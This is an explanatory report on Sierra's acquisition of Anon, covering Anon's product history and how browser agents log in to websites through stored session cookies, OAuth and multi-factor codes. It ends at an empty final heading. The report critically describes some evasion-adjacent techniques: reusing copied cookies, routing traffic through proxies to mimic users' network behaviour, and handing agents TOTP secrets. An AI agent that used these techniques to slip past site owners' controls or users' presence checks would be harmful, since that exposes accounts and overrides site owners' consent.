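# Sierra's acquisition of Anon: why a customer-service AI company bought a maker of browser agents

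## What did Sierra announce, and who are the two companies?

On 5 November 2026, Sierra announced that it was acquiring Anon. Sierra is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents to large businesses, which use them to deal with customers by phone and in writing. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it can look up an order and issue a refund, whereas a simple chatbot can only explain the refund policy. Anon is a startup whose software lets agents sign in to websites and use them as a person would.

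Anon's founder, Daniel Mason, announced the acquisition in a post on Sierra's blog, *Sierra acquires Anon* (Mason, 2026). He explained that Sierra's agents now take on jobs that run across several companies' systems, some of which are open only to a person with a browser and a login. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no independent report of the deal, so his post appears to be the only public account.

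### Agents, browsers and logins

Programs usually exchange data through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another without using web pages made for people. For example, when a shopper wants to return a pair of shoes, the retailer's agent sends a request through the order system's API, gets back the order details in a fixed format, and sends a second request to book the return. Sierra designed its agents around connections of this kind. In its 2024 launch post, Sierra described agents that upgrade a subscription in a client's customer database or sort out a furniture delivery in the client's order system. It promised that every interaction between an agent and such a system would be "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same result.

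An agent cannot work this way with a system that has no API, or none open to outsiders. Mason argued that this is the usual case, since most of what people do online happens behind a login, on pages designed for people. A browser agent is an AI agent that uses web pages by reading, clicking and typing. If the firm that delivers the shoes offers only a web page with a login box, a browser agent can log in, find the parcel and read its status.

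To log in, the agent needs credentials, such as a password or a one-time code, that prove to the website who is signing in. Many sites require a second proof besides the password, often a code sent to a phone, which is called multi-factor authentication. Once the site accepts the credentials, it opens a session, a signed-in state that it usually maintains with a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. Without sessions, a person would have to enter the password again on every page.

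A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot click on anything by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives the model tools, tracks its progress and handles errors. In a browser agent, the harness passes the current page to the model, the model produces an instruction such as "click the button marked Continue", and the harness carries out the click and passes back the resulting page. This loop repeats until the task ends or fails. Much of the engineering in a browser agent is therefore in the harness, and a startup can work on it without training its own model.

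### What Sierra bought

Mason wrote that Anon brings Sierra "our team's expertise and access to our technology". He said the technology includes software for signing in and handling credentials, infrastructure for running browsers, a harness, and a software development kit, which is code that other developers can embed in their own products. He also wrote that hundreds of customers had used the product and that Anon had completed hundreds of thousands of complex tasks for them, but he gave no data that outsiders could use to check either number.

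He was less definite about what Sierra's customers will get. When a job requires signing in to a website or entering information through a browser, Sierra's agents "will be able to carry more of the work through to completion". The post contains no product name or launch date.

A photograph shows Sierra's two founders with "the Anon team": Richárd Hruby, Hardik Patil and Mason himself. Mason did not say how many people worked at Anon or how many of them are moving to Sierra. USV, one of Anon's venture capital backers, wrote in an earlier post, *Our Investment in Anon*, of supporting "Daniel, Kai and the rest of the team". The photo caption does not name Kai, so the three people listed may not be everyone who built the company.

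Mason did not disclose the price or whether Sierra paid in cash or shares. He also did not make clear whether the deal has closed, since "Anon is joining Sierra" could describe a completed purchase or a pending one. The announcement thanks Anon's existing customers but gives them no information about the service they pay for. The change may be slight for those who are also Sierra's customers. Any company that had embedded Anon's kit in its own product would have to replace it if Sierra closed the service to outsiders.

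The phrase "access to our technology" also makes it unclear whether Sierra bought Anon outright. A company that buys another outright normally owns its code and doesn't need access to it. Technology companies also make looser deals, in which the buyer hires a startup's staff and licenses its software while the startup continues to exist as a legal entity. Mason's wording would fit a deal like that. But the title of his post uses the word "acquires", which better fits an outright purchase, and a founder writing a friendly blog post may not have chosen the word "access" carefully. Sierra is a private company and generally doesn't have to publish the contract, so the question may stay open.

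More was published about Sierra's earlier purchases. In July 2026 it bought Takeoff, a startup that made software for long-running agents. *Sierra Buys Takeoff, Launches Horizon Agent Platform* (Nicastro, 2026), on the trade site CMSWire, covered that deal and the launch of Horizon, Sierra's product for agents that pursue a goal over days, weeks or months. After Sierra bought Opera Tech, a Tokyo startup, the law firm Fenwick published a notice listing the lawyers who worked on the purchase.

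The press was still covering Sierra in November. On the day of the Anon announcement, The Next Web published *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026), which reported that the US insurer Guardian Life would use Sierra's agents for about 1 million calls a year about dental benefits. Sierra's founders did not mention Anon when they announced a funding round eighteen days later. All this suggests that the deal was small, but it doesn't show the price.

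### Sierra and its customers

Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, who founded Sierra, met at Google in 2005. Taylor, a co-creator of Google Maps, left two years later and later sold two companies of his own. Facebook bought the first, a social network called FriendFeed, and he became Facebook's chief technology officer. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, bought the second, Quip, for $750 million in 2016, and he eventually became co-chief executive of Salesforce. Bavor stayed at Google, where he managed products such as Gmail and Google Drive and later ran the virtual reality division.

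Robison (2024) reports in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million* that Bavor called Taylor in January 2023, moments after Taylor had resigned from Salesforce, and that the two decided over lunch in Palo Alto to start a company together, which became Sierra. That November, Taylor also became chair of OpenAI, whose models Sierra uses along with others. He told Robison that he did not see Sierra and OpenAI as direct competitors and could recuse himself where their interests overlapped.

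Sierra launched publicly on 13 February 2024, with 30 staff and four named clients: WeightWatchers, the radio company SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the shoe brand OluKai. It built agents for its clients instead of only selling them the tools. Bavor's reasoning was that "most people just want to buy a couch", not the lumber and fabric to make one. A typical agent used four or five AI models for each message it received, so one might write the reply while another guarded against invented facts.

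At that time, most of the agents did support work, such as tracking orders, troubleshooting devices and resetting passwords. Sierra wrote that by May 2026 its clients' agents were also processing insurance claims, originating and refinancing mortgages, and handling billing between healthcare providers and insurers. In two posts, Sierra reported that WeightWatchers' agent handled almost 70% of customer sessions in early 2024 and that the agent of Singtel, a telecoms company in Singapore, has a resolution rate of over 70%. Sierra did not explain in either post what counts as handling or resolving a case.

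Sierra's client list has moved towards old and heavily regulated companies. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), the 23 November post announcing the new funding round, Taylor and Bavor named JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC and Cigna as customers and counted hundreds more. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, by Sierra's count, almost half of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest US companies by revenue, are customers. In May, Sierra had put the share at over 40%. A customer may use Sierra for all of its calls or for one small product line, so the share shows little about how much these companies rely on it.

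### How large Sierra is beside Anon

Sierra is raising $1.75 billion in a round that values the whole company at $30 billion, led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Taylor and Bavor wrote "we're raising" and did not say that the round had closed. In May, Sierra announced a $950 million round at a valuation of over $15 billion, which Stanciuc puts at $15.8 billion. The valuation has therefore almost doubled in about six months.

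The same November post put Sierra's annual recurring revenue at over $400 million. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the amount a company expects to collect in a year from its current customers if they all stay. Many AI startups calculate it by multiplying one good month's revenue by 12, according to *Sierra's revenue flex*, a November 2025 article in the technology newsletter Sources. Taylor told the newsletter that Sierra instead adds up its contracts, which run for at least 12 months and are billed a year in advance.

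ARR is more reliable when it is a total of signed contracts, because a customer can't drop out the following month. But private companies can define ARR as they like, and the November 2026 post doesn't define it. Sierra also charges by the result, for instance per problem resolved, and such fees are hard to fix a year ahead. It is therefore unclear how much of the $400 million its customers have already committed to pay.

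Sierra's ARR has grown fast, however the company counts it. It was about $20 million in late 2024. A year later, seven quarters after its launch, Sierra announced that ARR had reached $100 million, and it passed $400 million in October 2026.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | ARR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $110 million in total | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Robison |
| November 2025 | Over $600 million in total | $10 billion | $100 million | Sources |
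| May 2026 | $950 million in one round | Over $15 billion | Not given | Sierra |
| November 2026 | $1.75 billion in one round, still "raising" | $30 billion | Over $400 million | Sierra |

Sierra's valuation tripled between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026 while its ARR quadrupled, so investors are now paying about 75 times ARR, down from about 100. At either multiple, they are betting on years of further growth. Sierra can pursue that growth by selling its agents to more companies or by giving the agents more kinds of work.

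Anon was far smaller than Sierra. Mason put its total funding at more than $13 million, so Sierra's new round is roughly 130 times as large. After the May round, Sierra said it had more than $1 billion to invest, so it could have paid Anon's investors many times what they had put in without much difficulty.

Taylor told Sources in November 2025 that Sierra was not yet looking for acquisitions. But he expected large companies in the field to eventually buy up the specialists, saying "you either earn the right to consolidate or you get consolidated." Sierra bought Takeoff eight months later and announced the purchase of Anon less than four months after that.

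## How did Anon come to build browser agents for large companies?

Daniel Mason and Kai Aichholz founded Anon in San Francisco in 2023. Preqin's *Anon*, an entry in a database of private companies, lists its legal name as Anonymity Labs, Inc. In three years Anon tried four products: a personal assistant, a login service for other developers' agents, browser agents for large companies, and a way for software companies to sign up agents as users. All four dealt with the problem that an agent can do little for a person on a website it can't sign in to.

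### The assistant and the login service

Before Anon, Mason co-founded Spring Labs, which worked on identity and data security for financial companies, and was later a partner at Framework Ventures, a venture capital firm. He had also co-founded Elemetric, a blockchain software startup, according to *Daniel M*, his profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts. Aichholz studied at MIT, worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and became chief technology officer of Alaffia Health. That company used machine learning to find fraud in healthcare claims, according to The Org's *Kai Aichholz*. Between them, the founders had worked in finance and healthcare, where Anon later found some of its largest customers.

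Mason wrote that when AI agents began to appear in early 2023, the problem of giving them a secure way to sign in as their users "felt familiar". Anon's first product, an AI personal assistant, "got a lot of early use", though he didn't say how much. The experience persuaded him that there was more to gain from supplying other companies' agents. Anyone building an assistant would need to get it into users' email, shopping and travel accounts. A company that solved this once could sell the solution to all these developers without having to guess which assistant the public would prefer.

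Mason called the new product "Plaid for AI agents". Plaid lets consumers link their bank accounts to financial apps, as PYMNTS's *Plaid CEO Says Its Next Five Years Will Look a Lot Different* explains, so a budgeting app can read a user's transactions without building its own connection to every bank. Anon wanted to do the same for any account with a login. A developer would embed Anon's code in an app, the user would give permission, and Anon would handle the login. The comparison is imperfect because a WhatsApp account and an Amazon account, unlike two bank accounts, have almost nothing in common after login.

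USV wrote that Anon's first product for developers was an API that let an app send and receive messages for its users on several popular messaging platforms. By April 2024, Anon was also working with companies that wanted to copy LinkedIn messages into recruiting records, collect orders that arrived over WhatsApp, or buy things and book tables on sites such as Amazon and OpenTable. Anon named the AI companies MultiOn, Delphi and Personal.ai as early customers.

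### The first investors

On 25 April 2024, Anon announced that it had raised $6.5 million, in a press release published by Venture Capital Access Online as *Anon Debuts Integration Platform for the Internet with $6.5M Funding*. Impatient Ventures and ex/ante led the pre-seed round, which a startup often raises before it has much to sell. Union Square Ventures (USV) and Abstract Ventures led the seed round that followed. *Anon Funding & Investors*, an entry on the jobs site Employbl, lists the pre-seed round at $2 million and the seed round at $4.5 million. Several founders and executives also invested their own money, including Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Ryan Hoover of Product Hunt and Scott Belsky, then chief product officer at Adobe.

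Mason described Anon in the press release as "critical infrastructure that doesn't involve AI itself". So at that point, Anon supplied the login for its customers' own agents.

USV's reasons for investing had more to do with the history of the web than with AI. In the web's original design, publishers controlled websites and users controlled the browser. The specification for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, called the browser the "user agent". USV argued that the web had since moved away from this design. Many services now let users in only through the service's own app or web page, partly because they depend on advertising and partly because closed apps are safer and more convenient on phones. An AI agent that works for the user is a new kind of user agent, and closed services shut it out. USV therefore saw a need for an "identity layer" through which any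 such agent could reach its user's accounts.

The argument assumes that a user's permission should be enough, whatever the website's owner thinks. USV also had individuals in mind when it wrote of returning "control to users", but a year later Anon was turning away from consumer agents to work for large companies.

### Why Anon gave up its startup customers

Anon explained the change in *From Authentication to Automation*, an undated post that is probably from the first half of 2025, since it promised a new version of the product by the third quarter of that year. The launch had brought in nearly 70 paying customers, and revenue from them was growing every month. Anon decided to let the startups among them go. It didn't say how many there were, or whether it cut off their service or just stopped trying to keep them.

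One reason was that the startups' agents did work of little value. They scraped social media profiles and booked flights, which saved a few minutes. Anon called this automating tasks, whereas its enterprise clients were automating jobs, which it defined as "repeatable workflows that save millions, not minutes". In InProd's *The Infrastructure of Trust for Agents with Daniel Mason (Anon)*, an undated podcast episode, Mason discussed the related idea that the most successful uses of AI so far might be few but very deep.

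The difference matters because a browser automation costs roughly the same to build and maintain no matter how often it runs. Suppose making one work reliably on a website takes $15,000 of an engineer's time. A traveller who books four flights a year and saves fifteen minutes on each gains an hour a year, and won't pay much for that. A company that employs twenty clerks at $50,000 each to copy figures from that website spends $1 million a year on the work. If the automation replaces even a tenth of that work, the company recovers the $15,000 in about two months.

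But a million travellers would together save a million hours, so flight booking is not a trivial market. A startup has only a few thousand users, who fly with dozens of airlines and each expect the agent to work on theirs. A company that already had a very large number of users could spread the engineering cost over all of them, which would make Anon's argument much weaker. The argument is better read as a reason for small suppliers to avoid consumer agents than as proof that consumer agents can't be profitable.

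Anon presented this almost as a general law, writing that the distinction "would prove fatal for many consumer agent companies". The companies its post listed as part of the 2024 boom are mixed evidence for this. Two of them, Humane and Rabbit, sold their own gadgets, whose success depended on more than browser automation.

The other reason was control, since Anon's software could "open the door" to a website but the customer's own agent did everything after that. "Their failure was our failure," Anon wrote. If the agent signed in but then misread the page or clicked the wrong button, the flight didn't get booked and the customer had no reason to keep paying for the login.

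Anon took on the whole workflow because selling the same login service to bigger companies would not have solved this problem. Its agents would sign in, move through the pages, copy out the data, convert it to a format the client's systems accept, and deliver it. Anon argued that large companies had only three other ways to get such work done, all of them poor. They could hire people, which is expensive. They could write their own browser automations, which break and need constant repair. Or they could use general "computer use" software, in which an AI model operates a screen. Anon called this software "great for demos, unreliable in production". The new product still used Anon's login technology as its first step.

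Anon cited "over 80-fold" growth in its contract values as evidence that the change had worked, but it didn't give a base figure or say whether it meant the average contract or the total. If a startup had paid $100 a month, a contract 80 times as large would be $96,000 a year, which is plausible but unremarkable for a large company. An average also rises when a company drops its smallest customers. For example, if a company had 65 startups paying $1,000 a year each and three enterprises paying $100,000 each, dropping the startups would raise its average contract about 19-fold, from roughly $5,400 to $100,000, while reducing its total revenue.

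### The offer to software companies

In February 2026 Anon began to promote something quite different: a service for software companies that wanted AI agents as users. It called the service AgentGate. Anon's *Building an agent onboarding flow* (2026) sets out how such a sign-up could work:

1. The software company puts a small file at a standard address on its website, listing what the product does and where agents can register.
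2. An agent reads the file and sends in its own name, its maker's name and the email address of the person it works for.
3. The software company emails that person, who clicks a link to confirm.
4. The agent requests an API key that covers only the functions it needs, and starts work.

Anon said the whole process took about five minutes, most of it spent waiting for the person to click. The person could cancel the key at any time.

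Anon's earlier login service had taken agents into websites whose owners had made no provision for them. AgentGate instead depended on those owners, who would also be its paying customers. It didn't need a browser, either. A few months after selling browser agents, Anon wrote that AI agents "don't browse" and "don't click through wizards."

Anon made a commercial case for the new service in *The agent economy* (2026). It argued that coding agents already help developers choose which software to buy, that other agents would soon sign up for products themselves, and that companies with sign-up pages built only for people would lose that business. As evidence, it claimed that agents made their first API call 47 seconds after signing up, compared with 4.2 days for people, and brought in 1.4 times as much revenue per account. Anon cited no source for either figure and had a service to sell, so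 the figures are weak evidence.

Anon also built a benchmark that scored 844 websites on how easily an agent could start using them. *How we built the AgentGate benchmark* (2026) explains that a site lost 25 points if signing up required a person to do anything, including click a link in an email. The sign-up process Anon recommends in its guide includes that click, so a company that followed the guide would still have lost the points.

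There is little sign that AgentGate got far. In March 2026 Anon was collecting names for a waiting list, and in April its *Documentation* page was still marked "Coming Soon". The site index that Anon generated on 9 May lists 25 blog posts from 18 to 27 February, twelve of them from the last day, and nothing later. That pattern looks more like a test of demand than an established line of business. By 20 November AgentGate had disappeared from the homepage. Mason left it out of his history of the company, and Anon doesn't appear to have announced its end.

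Anon probably never stopped working for large companies. Mason wrote in November 2026 that over the past year Anon had built and deployed agents for its largest customers in banking, healthcare and enterprise software. It could have sold to them through meetings and referrals while its website advertised something else.

### What happened to Anon 2.0

Anon had promised that Anon 2.0, due in the third quarter of 2025, would let customers create automations without writing code. Anon's homepage of 20 November 2026 doesn't use that name, but it describes a product that fits. A customer records a workflow by carrying it out once, edits it by dragging and dropping steps, tests it in a browser that Anon hosts, and then puts it to work. So Anon 2.0 seems to have come out in some form, though Anon hasn't published the release date.

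The text of that homepage may be older than 2026. It repeats the three poor alternatives from the 2025 post almost word for word, including the line about computer use software being good only for demos, though by 2026 Mason was crediting better models with making browser agents far more reliable. The latest date on the page is July 2025, when Anon completed a security audit. Anon may have written the page in the second half of 2025, replaced it with the AgentGate offer, and later put it back.

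The page also presents a narrower product than the one Mason described to Sierra's readers. Its slogan is "Agents that turn login screens into data streams", and it is mostly about getting data out of websites. Mason put more weight on taking actions, such as filling out forms. Experience with extracting data only partly carries over to taking actions, because an agent that copies the wrong figure can often try again, while one that submits the wrong form may have changed somebody's account.

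### Customers, money and a missing co-founder

Anon counted "nearly 70" paying customers in 2025, but in the acquisition post Mason wrote that its product was "used by hundreds of customers, from AI startups to publicly traded companies". The two numbers probably measure different things. Mason's could include everyone who had ever used the product, including the startups that left and developers who never paid. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anon had just given up its startup customers, and replacing them with well over a hundred large companies would have been a success worth announcing.

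Few of these customers have spoken publicly about Anon. Its homepage carries seven testimonials, five of them from people who had invested in Anon or whose firms had. Only one, from a product lead at Homebase, clearly describes using the product. He praised Anon for helping to create "fast and friendly solutions" for Homebase's small business customers. Mason wrote that some of Anon's enterprise customers were also Sierra's, but he didn't name them.

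Anon had raised $6.5 million by April 2024 and more than $13 million in total, so at least $6.5 million must have arrived later. It may have come from the round recorded in Startup Intros' database entry *Seed funding round for Anon raising $8M in November 2024*. The entry lists Gokul Rajaram and Scott Belsky, who had both invested earlier, which suggests that it concerns the right company. But an $8 million round would bring the total to $14.5 million, and the entry gives $13 million. The $8 million may include some money that Anon had already counted, or the database may be wrong. Anon doesn't seem to have announced the round.

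It is also unclear whether Aichholz was still at Anon when Sierra bought it. The April 2024 press release names him as co-founder, and his undated profile on The Org still lists him as chief technology officer. Mason's announcement doesn't name him, although it thanks "everyone who built Anon with me". He may have left after the spring of 2024, or he may just have missed the photograph, since his profile gives his location as Los Angeles.

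## How does an agent sign in to a website that has no API?

Sierra has not published how it will build Anon's technology into its own product. The most detailed evidence on how an agent could sign in without an API is therefore Anon's developer documentation, written in about 2024 and 2025. Research papers from 2026 describe how engineers build the rest of a browser agent.

Mason gave prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment, as one example of the work Sierra's agents now take on. To get it, a US clinic sends the insurer medical documents that justify the treatment, as Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) explain in *χ-Bench*. Suppose a clinic wants approval for an MRI scan of a patient's knee, and the insurer takes such requests only through a portal, a website where clinics sign in to deal with the insurer. Some other insurers will also have an electronic route,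 because US rules from 2024 require it, according to *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026).

### What happens when a person logs in

The clinic's clerk first types her username and password. Availity, a website that US clinics use to deal with several insurers, also requires multi-factor authentication for everyone who logs in to its main service directly, according to its *FAQ*.

During a one-time setup, Availity displays a secret key, and the clerk copies it into an authenticator app on her phone. The app combines the key with the current time to produce a six-digit code, which changes about every half minute. Availity makes the same calculation and checks that the codes match. She has to enter a code only in certain situations, such as when she logs in from a new device. Availity's *Changes to multi-factor authentication* says that since June 2025 new users can no longer choose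 to get codes by text message or phone call, which are easier for attackers to intercept.

After the login, the session cookie holds a long random string, which the user's browser sends back with every request. NIST, the US standards institute, treats possession of this secret as the basis for continuing a session. If someone copies the cookie into a different browser, that browser can usually continue the session. This lets a person share a logged-in session with an agent, but it also makes a stolen cookie dangerous.

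Sites limit the danger by ending sessions. A social network may keep a user signed in for months, while a bank may end the session after a few idle minutes. NIST's *Session Management* explains that making users log in again periodically confirms that the right person still controls the session. This matters because the cookie is only one authentication factor, even if the login required two.

### What OAuth does, and why many sites don't offer it

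Copying a cookie is a workaround. The standard way to let a program use someone's account is OAuth, in which the website issues the program a token that grants limited access. Most people have seen it as the "Sign in with Google" button.

If the insurer supported OAuth, the clinic's software would send the clerk to the insurer's own login page, so the software would never receive her password. After she logged in, the insurer would display a consent screen that named the software and listed the permissions it was requesting. If she agreed, the insurer would send the software a short-lived code, which the software would exchange for an access token. It would attach the token to every request to the insurer's API.

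The permissions on the consent screen are called scopes. In Anon's *Implementing OAuth for AI agents* (2026), a guide for software companies, one scope lets an agent read projects and another lets it change them. The insurer could similarly offer a scope that lets the agent file authorization requests without giving it access to the clinic's payment details. Tokens also expire after a set time, an hour in Anon's example, whether or not the clerk is still at her desk. A token may remain valid long after she has logged out, according to OpenID Foundation Japan's *Session Management*, a copy of earlier NIST guidance. OAuth also has a version for programs that act in their own name, which needs no browser or person.

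OAuth works only if the website supports it. The insurer would have to build the consent screen, a server that issues tokens and an API that accepts them, and no outside company can do that for it. A token also wouldn't work on the portal's ordinary pages, which require a session cookie. Anon found in early 2026 that 77.3% of 163 software companies supported OAuth. The share is probably lower among insurers, hospitals and government offices, because software companies have unusually strong reasons to let other programs connect to their products.

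### How Anon stored a login

Anon's method needed nothing from the website. In the clinic's case, the flow that Anon documented would work like this:

1. The clerk clicks a "Connect Account" button in the clinic's software, which opens a window supplied by Anon.
2. Anon prompts her to install an extension for the Chrome browser.
3. She logs in on the insurer's own page and types in the six-digit code herself.
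4. The extension detects that the login has succeeded and collects the session's cookies. Anon checks the session, encrypts it and stores it.
5. When the clinic has a request to file, its software fetches the session from Anon and opens a browser with the cookies already in place. The portal displays the pages the clerk would see.
6. When the session expires, Anon asks her to log in again.

For the fifth step, Anon's *Run Authenticated Sessions* said a developer's program could act "as if you were the user". By default the browser ran on Anon's servers without a visible window, but the developer could show the user a live view of it. It closed after 15 minutes unless the developer set a longer limit, according to Anon's *Typescript SDK Reference*. Anon has presumably changed much of this since, because Mason wrote in 2026 that its agents could run for hours on a single task.

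Anon also sent the browser's traffic through proxies, or intermediary computers, to "mimic the network behavior of your users". Anon (2025) noted in a post on session management that some sites tie a login to the internet address it came from. If the clerk logs in from Ohio and her session appears a minute later in a data centre in Virginia, the portal may end the session or require a new code. A proxy makes the move less visible, which is one thing a website's owner might object to.

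The extension needed permission to read cookies, run code in web pages and look at the current tab to see whether the user had finished logging in. Anon asked for these permissions on every website because it couldn't know in advance which account a user would connect.

Although the extension was general, Anon conceded that it had to maintain separate code for each site and that its support could lag behind a site's security updates. Sites differ in how they handle second factors, expiry and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and they keep changing. The sites Anon listed for custom scripts included Uber, Delta, Amazon and OpenTable, but no insurers. The clinic example therefore goes beyond what Anon documented, though it fits the healthcare customers Anon found later.

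### When the clerk isn't there

The documented flow needs a person to log in again when the session expires. If that happens at night, the agent has to wait until the clerk comes to work. An agent that could log in by itself would need her password, and Anon's accounts of whether it kept passwords are hard to reconcile. Anon's documentation page *Security* states that it stored only encrypted session data, never usernames or passwords. But Anon's *Secure Credential Management at Scale* (2025) describes a system that collected users' credentials and made them available "on-demand", as encrypted packages that existed only in memory.

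Both could be true if Anon held a password only long enough to finish a job. To log in again the next day, it would then have needed to get the password from somewhere else, such as a password vault run by the client. Anon didn't explain this.

The six-digit code raises a similar problem. The agent can pause and ask the clerk for it, which is simple but requires her to answer before the code changes. The alternative, also technically easy, is to give the agent the secret key from which the authenticator app calculates the codes. The code doesn't have to come from a phone; Availity suggests browser-based authenticators for offices that ban mobile phones. With both the password and the key, software could log in without the clerk there. The code would then no longer show that she was present, and one break-in at the company that held both secrets would expose the account.

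Mason wrote that Anon's agents could handle multi-factor authentication but did not say which of these methods they used. With any of them, the harness needs to limit attempts, because Availity locks an account after too many wrong codes.

### OAuth and stored sessions compared

| | OAuth token | Stored session |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The user agrees on the website's consent screen, and the website issues the token | The user logs in and shares the session, and the website plays no part |
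| How narrow it is | Only the scopes that the user approved | Everything the user can do in the account |
| How long it lasts | Until the token expires, unless the website renews it | Until the website ends the session |
| Who can revoke it | The user or the website, for one app at a time | The user by logging out, the developer by deleting the session, or the website by ending it |

OAuth's narrower access matters most for the clinic. The clerk's account may let her see every patient's insurance details, and a copy of her session gives the same access. The clinic can program its software to open only the authorization pages, but that limit holds only if the software works correctly. With OAuth, the insurer's server would refuse any request outside the scope.

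A clinic can close part of this gap by giving the agent its own account. On Cigna Healthcare's portal, users see the page for authorization requests only if their account has a particular permission, which the clinic's access manager can arrange (Cigna Healthcare, 2025). An account with that permission and few others would limit the agent's access rather like an OAuth scope. However, the insurer's terms may not allow a program to hold such an account.

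Anon told users that they could withdraw access at any time by logging out of the website. But the clerk and the agent share one session, so if she logs out every evening, she may cut off the agent without meaning to. With OAuth, she could log out as often as she liked without cutting off the agent, and could remove the clinic's software from her account without affecting anything else.

### What the agent sees after the login

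Once the portal is open, the agent starts its loop of observing, acting and checking. The harness can give the model a page in several forms. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia homepage in three of them: HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page; an accessibility tree; and a screenshot. The accessibility tree lists the page's headings, links, buttons and boxes, and browsers produce it mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. Each item has a label, so a line from the insurer's portal might be "[41] text box, date of birth", and the model would answer with an instruction to fill box 41. If the model gets only a screenshot, it has to give the box's position in pixels.

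The list is easier to act on, and, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out, it can include a button that wouldn't appear in a screenshot until the agent scrolled down. For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitations of two insurers' portals, a health record system and a fax service. Agents generally did better with the list than with screenshots, but the researchers had given every element a clean, stable label, which they warned real portals seldom have.

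Screenshots are useful because they show what a person would see. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes sites that use a special font to hide numbers from programs. The page's code contains meaningless characters, which only the site's own font draws as digits, so an agent could read the number from a screenshot but not from the code.

The model also needs to know what it has already done. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, a September 2026 paper, describes a harness that gives the model the task, its last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of the elements it can click. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces the oldest steps with a short summary. A summary can easily lose a detail such as a diagnosis code, so Bedi and colleagues gave their agents a place to write notes, but the agents often failed to write down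 what they would need later.

### How a right decision becomes a wrong click

Much of the engineering goes into carrying out actions. Han built an agent that worked from screenshots and came second in a 2026 competition on live websites. At first, every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance across and down the page. The AI provider's system had shrunk each screenshot before the model saw it. The model chose the right spot on the smaller image, but Han's code treated its coordinates as positions on the full-size screen.

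Drop-down menus caused a different failure. Browsers draw some of them outside the page, so the open menu never appears in the screenshot. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Han added a separate action that sets the menu's value directly. If Cigna Healthcare's portal used such menus, an agent would quickly run into this problem there, because the portal's form consists largely of drop-downs in which each choice determines the next options.

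The harness must then check whether the action worked. When Han's agent types into a box, the harness reads back the box's contents. After a click, it compares the page with its earlier state, including the address, title and amount of text. An early version checked only the main page and missed changes inside embedded ones, so it reported successful clicks as failures and the model abandoned actions that had worked. *Tactile* (2026) recommends that when a computer-operating agent has only weak evidence that a step succeeded, the harness should record the uncertainty instead of treating the step as done.

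### Scripts and models

A program can also work through the portal without an AI model. A programmer writes a fixed script that sets out each step in advance, such as opening a page, entering the date of birth in a box and clicking a button. Anon's early customers could use its stored sessions with scripts like this. Anon's *Using Playwright* recommended Playwright, a free library for controlling browsers, and advised developers to wait until each element had loaded and to plan for errors and delays.

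A script is fast and cheap, and it does the same thing every time, so a clinic can test it before trusting it with patients' records. It fails in situations the programmer didn't expect. For some patients, Cigna Healthcare's portal replaces the button that starts a request with one marked "Next Steps". A script written to click only the first button would stop there. The programmer could add a rule for the second, but would have to keep adding rules as the portal changed.

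A model can read a new button and the instructions behind it. It costs more to run than a script because the harness has to call it at every step, and it may make a different choice on another visit to the same page. It can also make a mistake that looks reasonable, such as picking a similar procedure from a list, where a script would have stopped with an error.

Engineers can combine scripts and models in one job. Bedi and colleagues used Playwright to carry out the actions that their models chose. Cloudflare, which rents out browsers for programs to control, tells its customers how to connect AI models to those browsers with Playwright or a tool called Stagehand. *Web$hell* (2026) describes another design, Agent-E, in which one component plans the steps and a second operates the browser. For the clinic, it would make sense to script the patient search, which is the same every time, and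 have a model decide which documents support the request.

### From the form to the reference number

The agent begins in the clinic's records, where it collects the patient's details, the diagnosis code, the code for a knee MRI and the doctor's notes. Bedi and colleagues advised their agents to download the notes before opening the portal, because leaving a half-finished form to fetch a document could lose everything on it.

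The agent then opens the portal with the clerk's saved session. This time the portal treats the browser as a new device and displays a box for a six-digit code. The harness recognises the page, pauses the job and messages the clerk. She replies with the code, the agent enters it, and the harness saves the renewed session. Research on the later steps often skips signing in. Bedi and colleagues left one-time codes, CAPTCHAs and session timeouts out of their imitation portals, so their results show how well agents handle the paperwork but not whether they could sign in to real portals.

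Cigna Healthcare's guide illustrates the next steps. The agent searches for the patient by ID, name and date of birth, and confirms the match. It selects the facility that will do the scan and enters the codes. The portal then shows whether the scan needs authorization. If it doesn't, the agent can download a confirmation and stop.

If it does, the agent continues to a longer form and attaches the doctor's notes. Cigna accepts up to ten files of up to 20 megabytes each with the first request. Uploads can be difficult for an agent that relies on screenshots, because the window for choosing a file belongs to the operating system, not the web page. A harness can avoid this problem by passing the file directly to the page.

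The last page before submission lists everything the agent has entered. This is a good point for a person, or a program that compares the entries with the clinic's records, to check them, because the insurer has not yet received the request. The agent then clicks "Submit" and looks for a confirmation, since the click alone is little evidence that the insurer received the request. Acentra's *2026 Provider Portal Instructions All providers* (2026), a guide to another US portal, tells clinics to look for a message in the lower right-hand corner after they send documents. An agent that moves on too quickly could miss it.

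If the connection fails just after the click, the agent can't tell whether the request went through, and trying again might create a second one. Cigna Healthcare's system blocks a duplicate if it detects it in time, but sometimes the duplicate goes through and the warning appears only afterwards. Before trying again, a careful agent would check the clinic's list of requests for the one it just tried to submit.

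When the confirmation appears, the agent copies the reference number into the patient's record so the clinic's staff can find the request if the insurer calls. The request may stay pending for days, and the insurer may ask for more documents. By the time the agent goes back to check, the session will probably have expired, so the clerk will have to log in again.

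## Why does Sierra want agents that can use websites?

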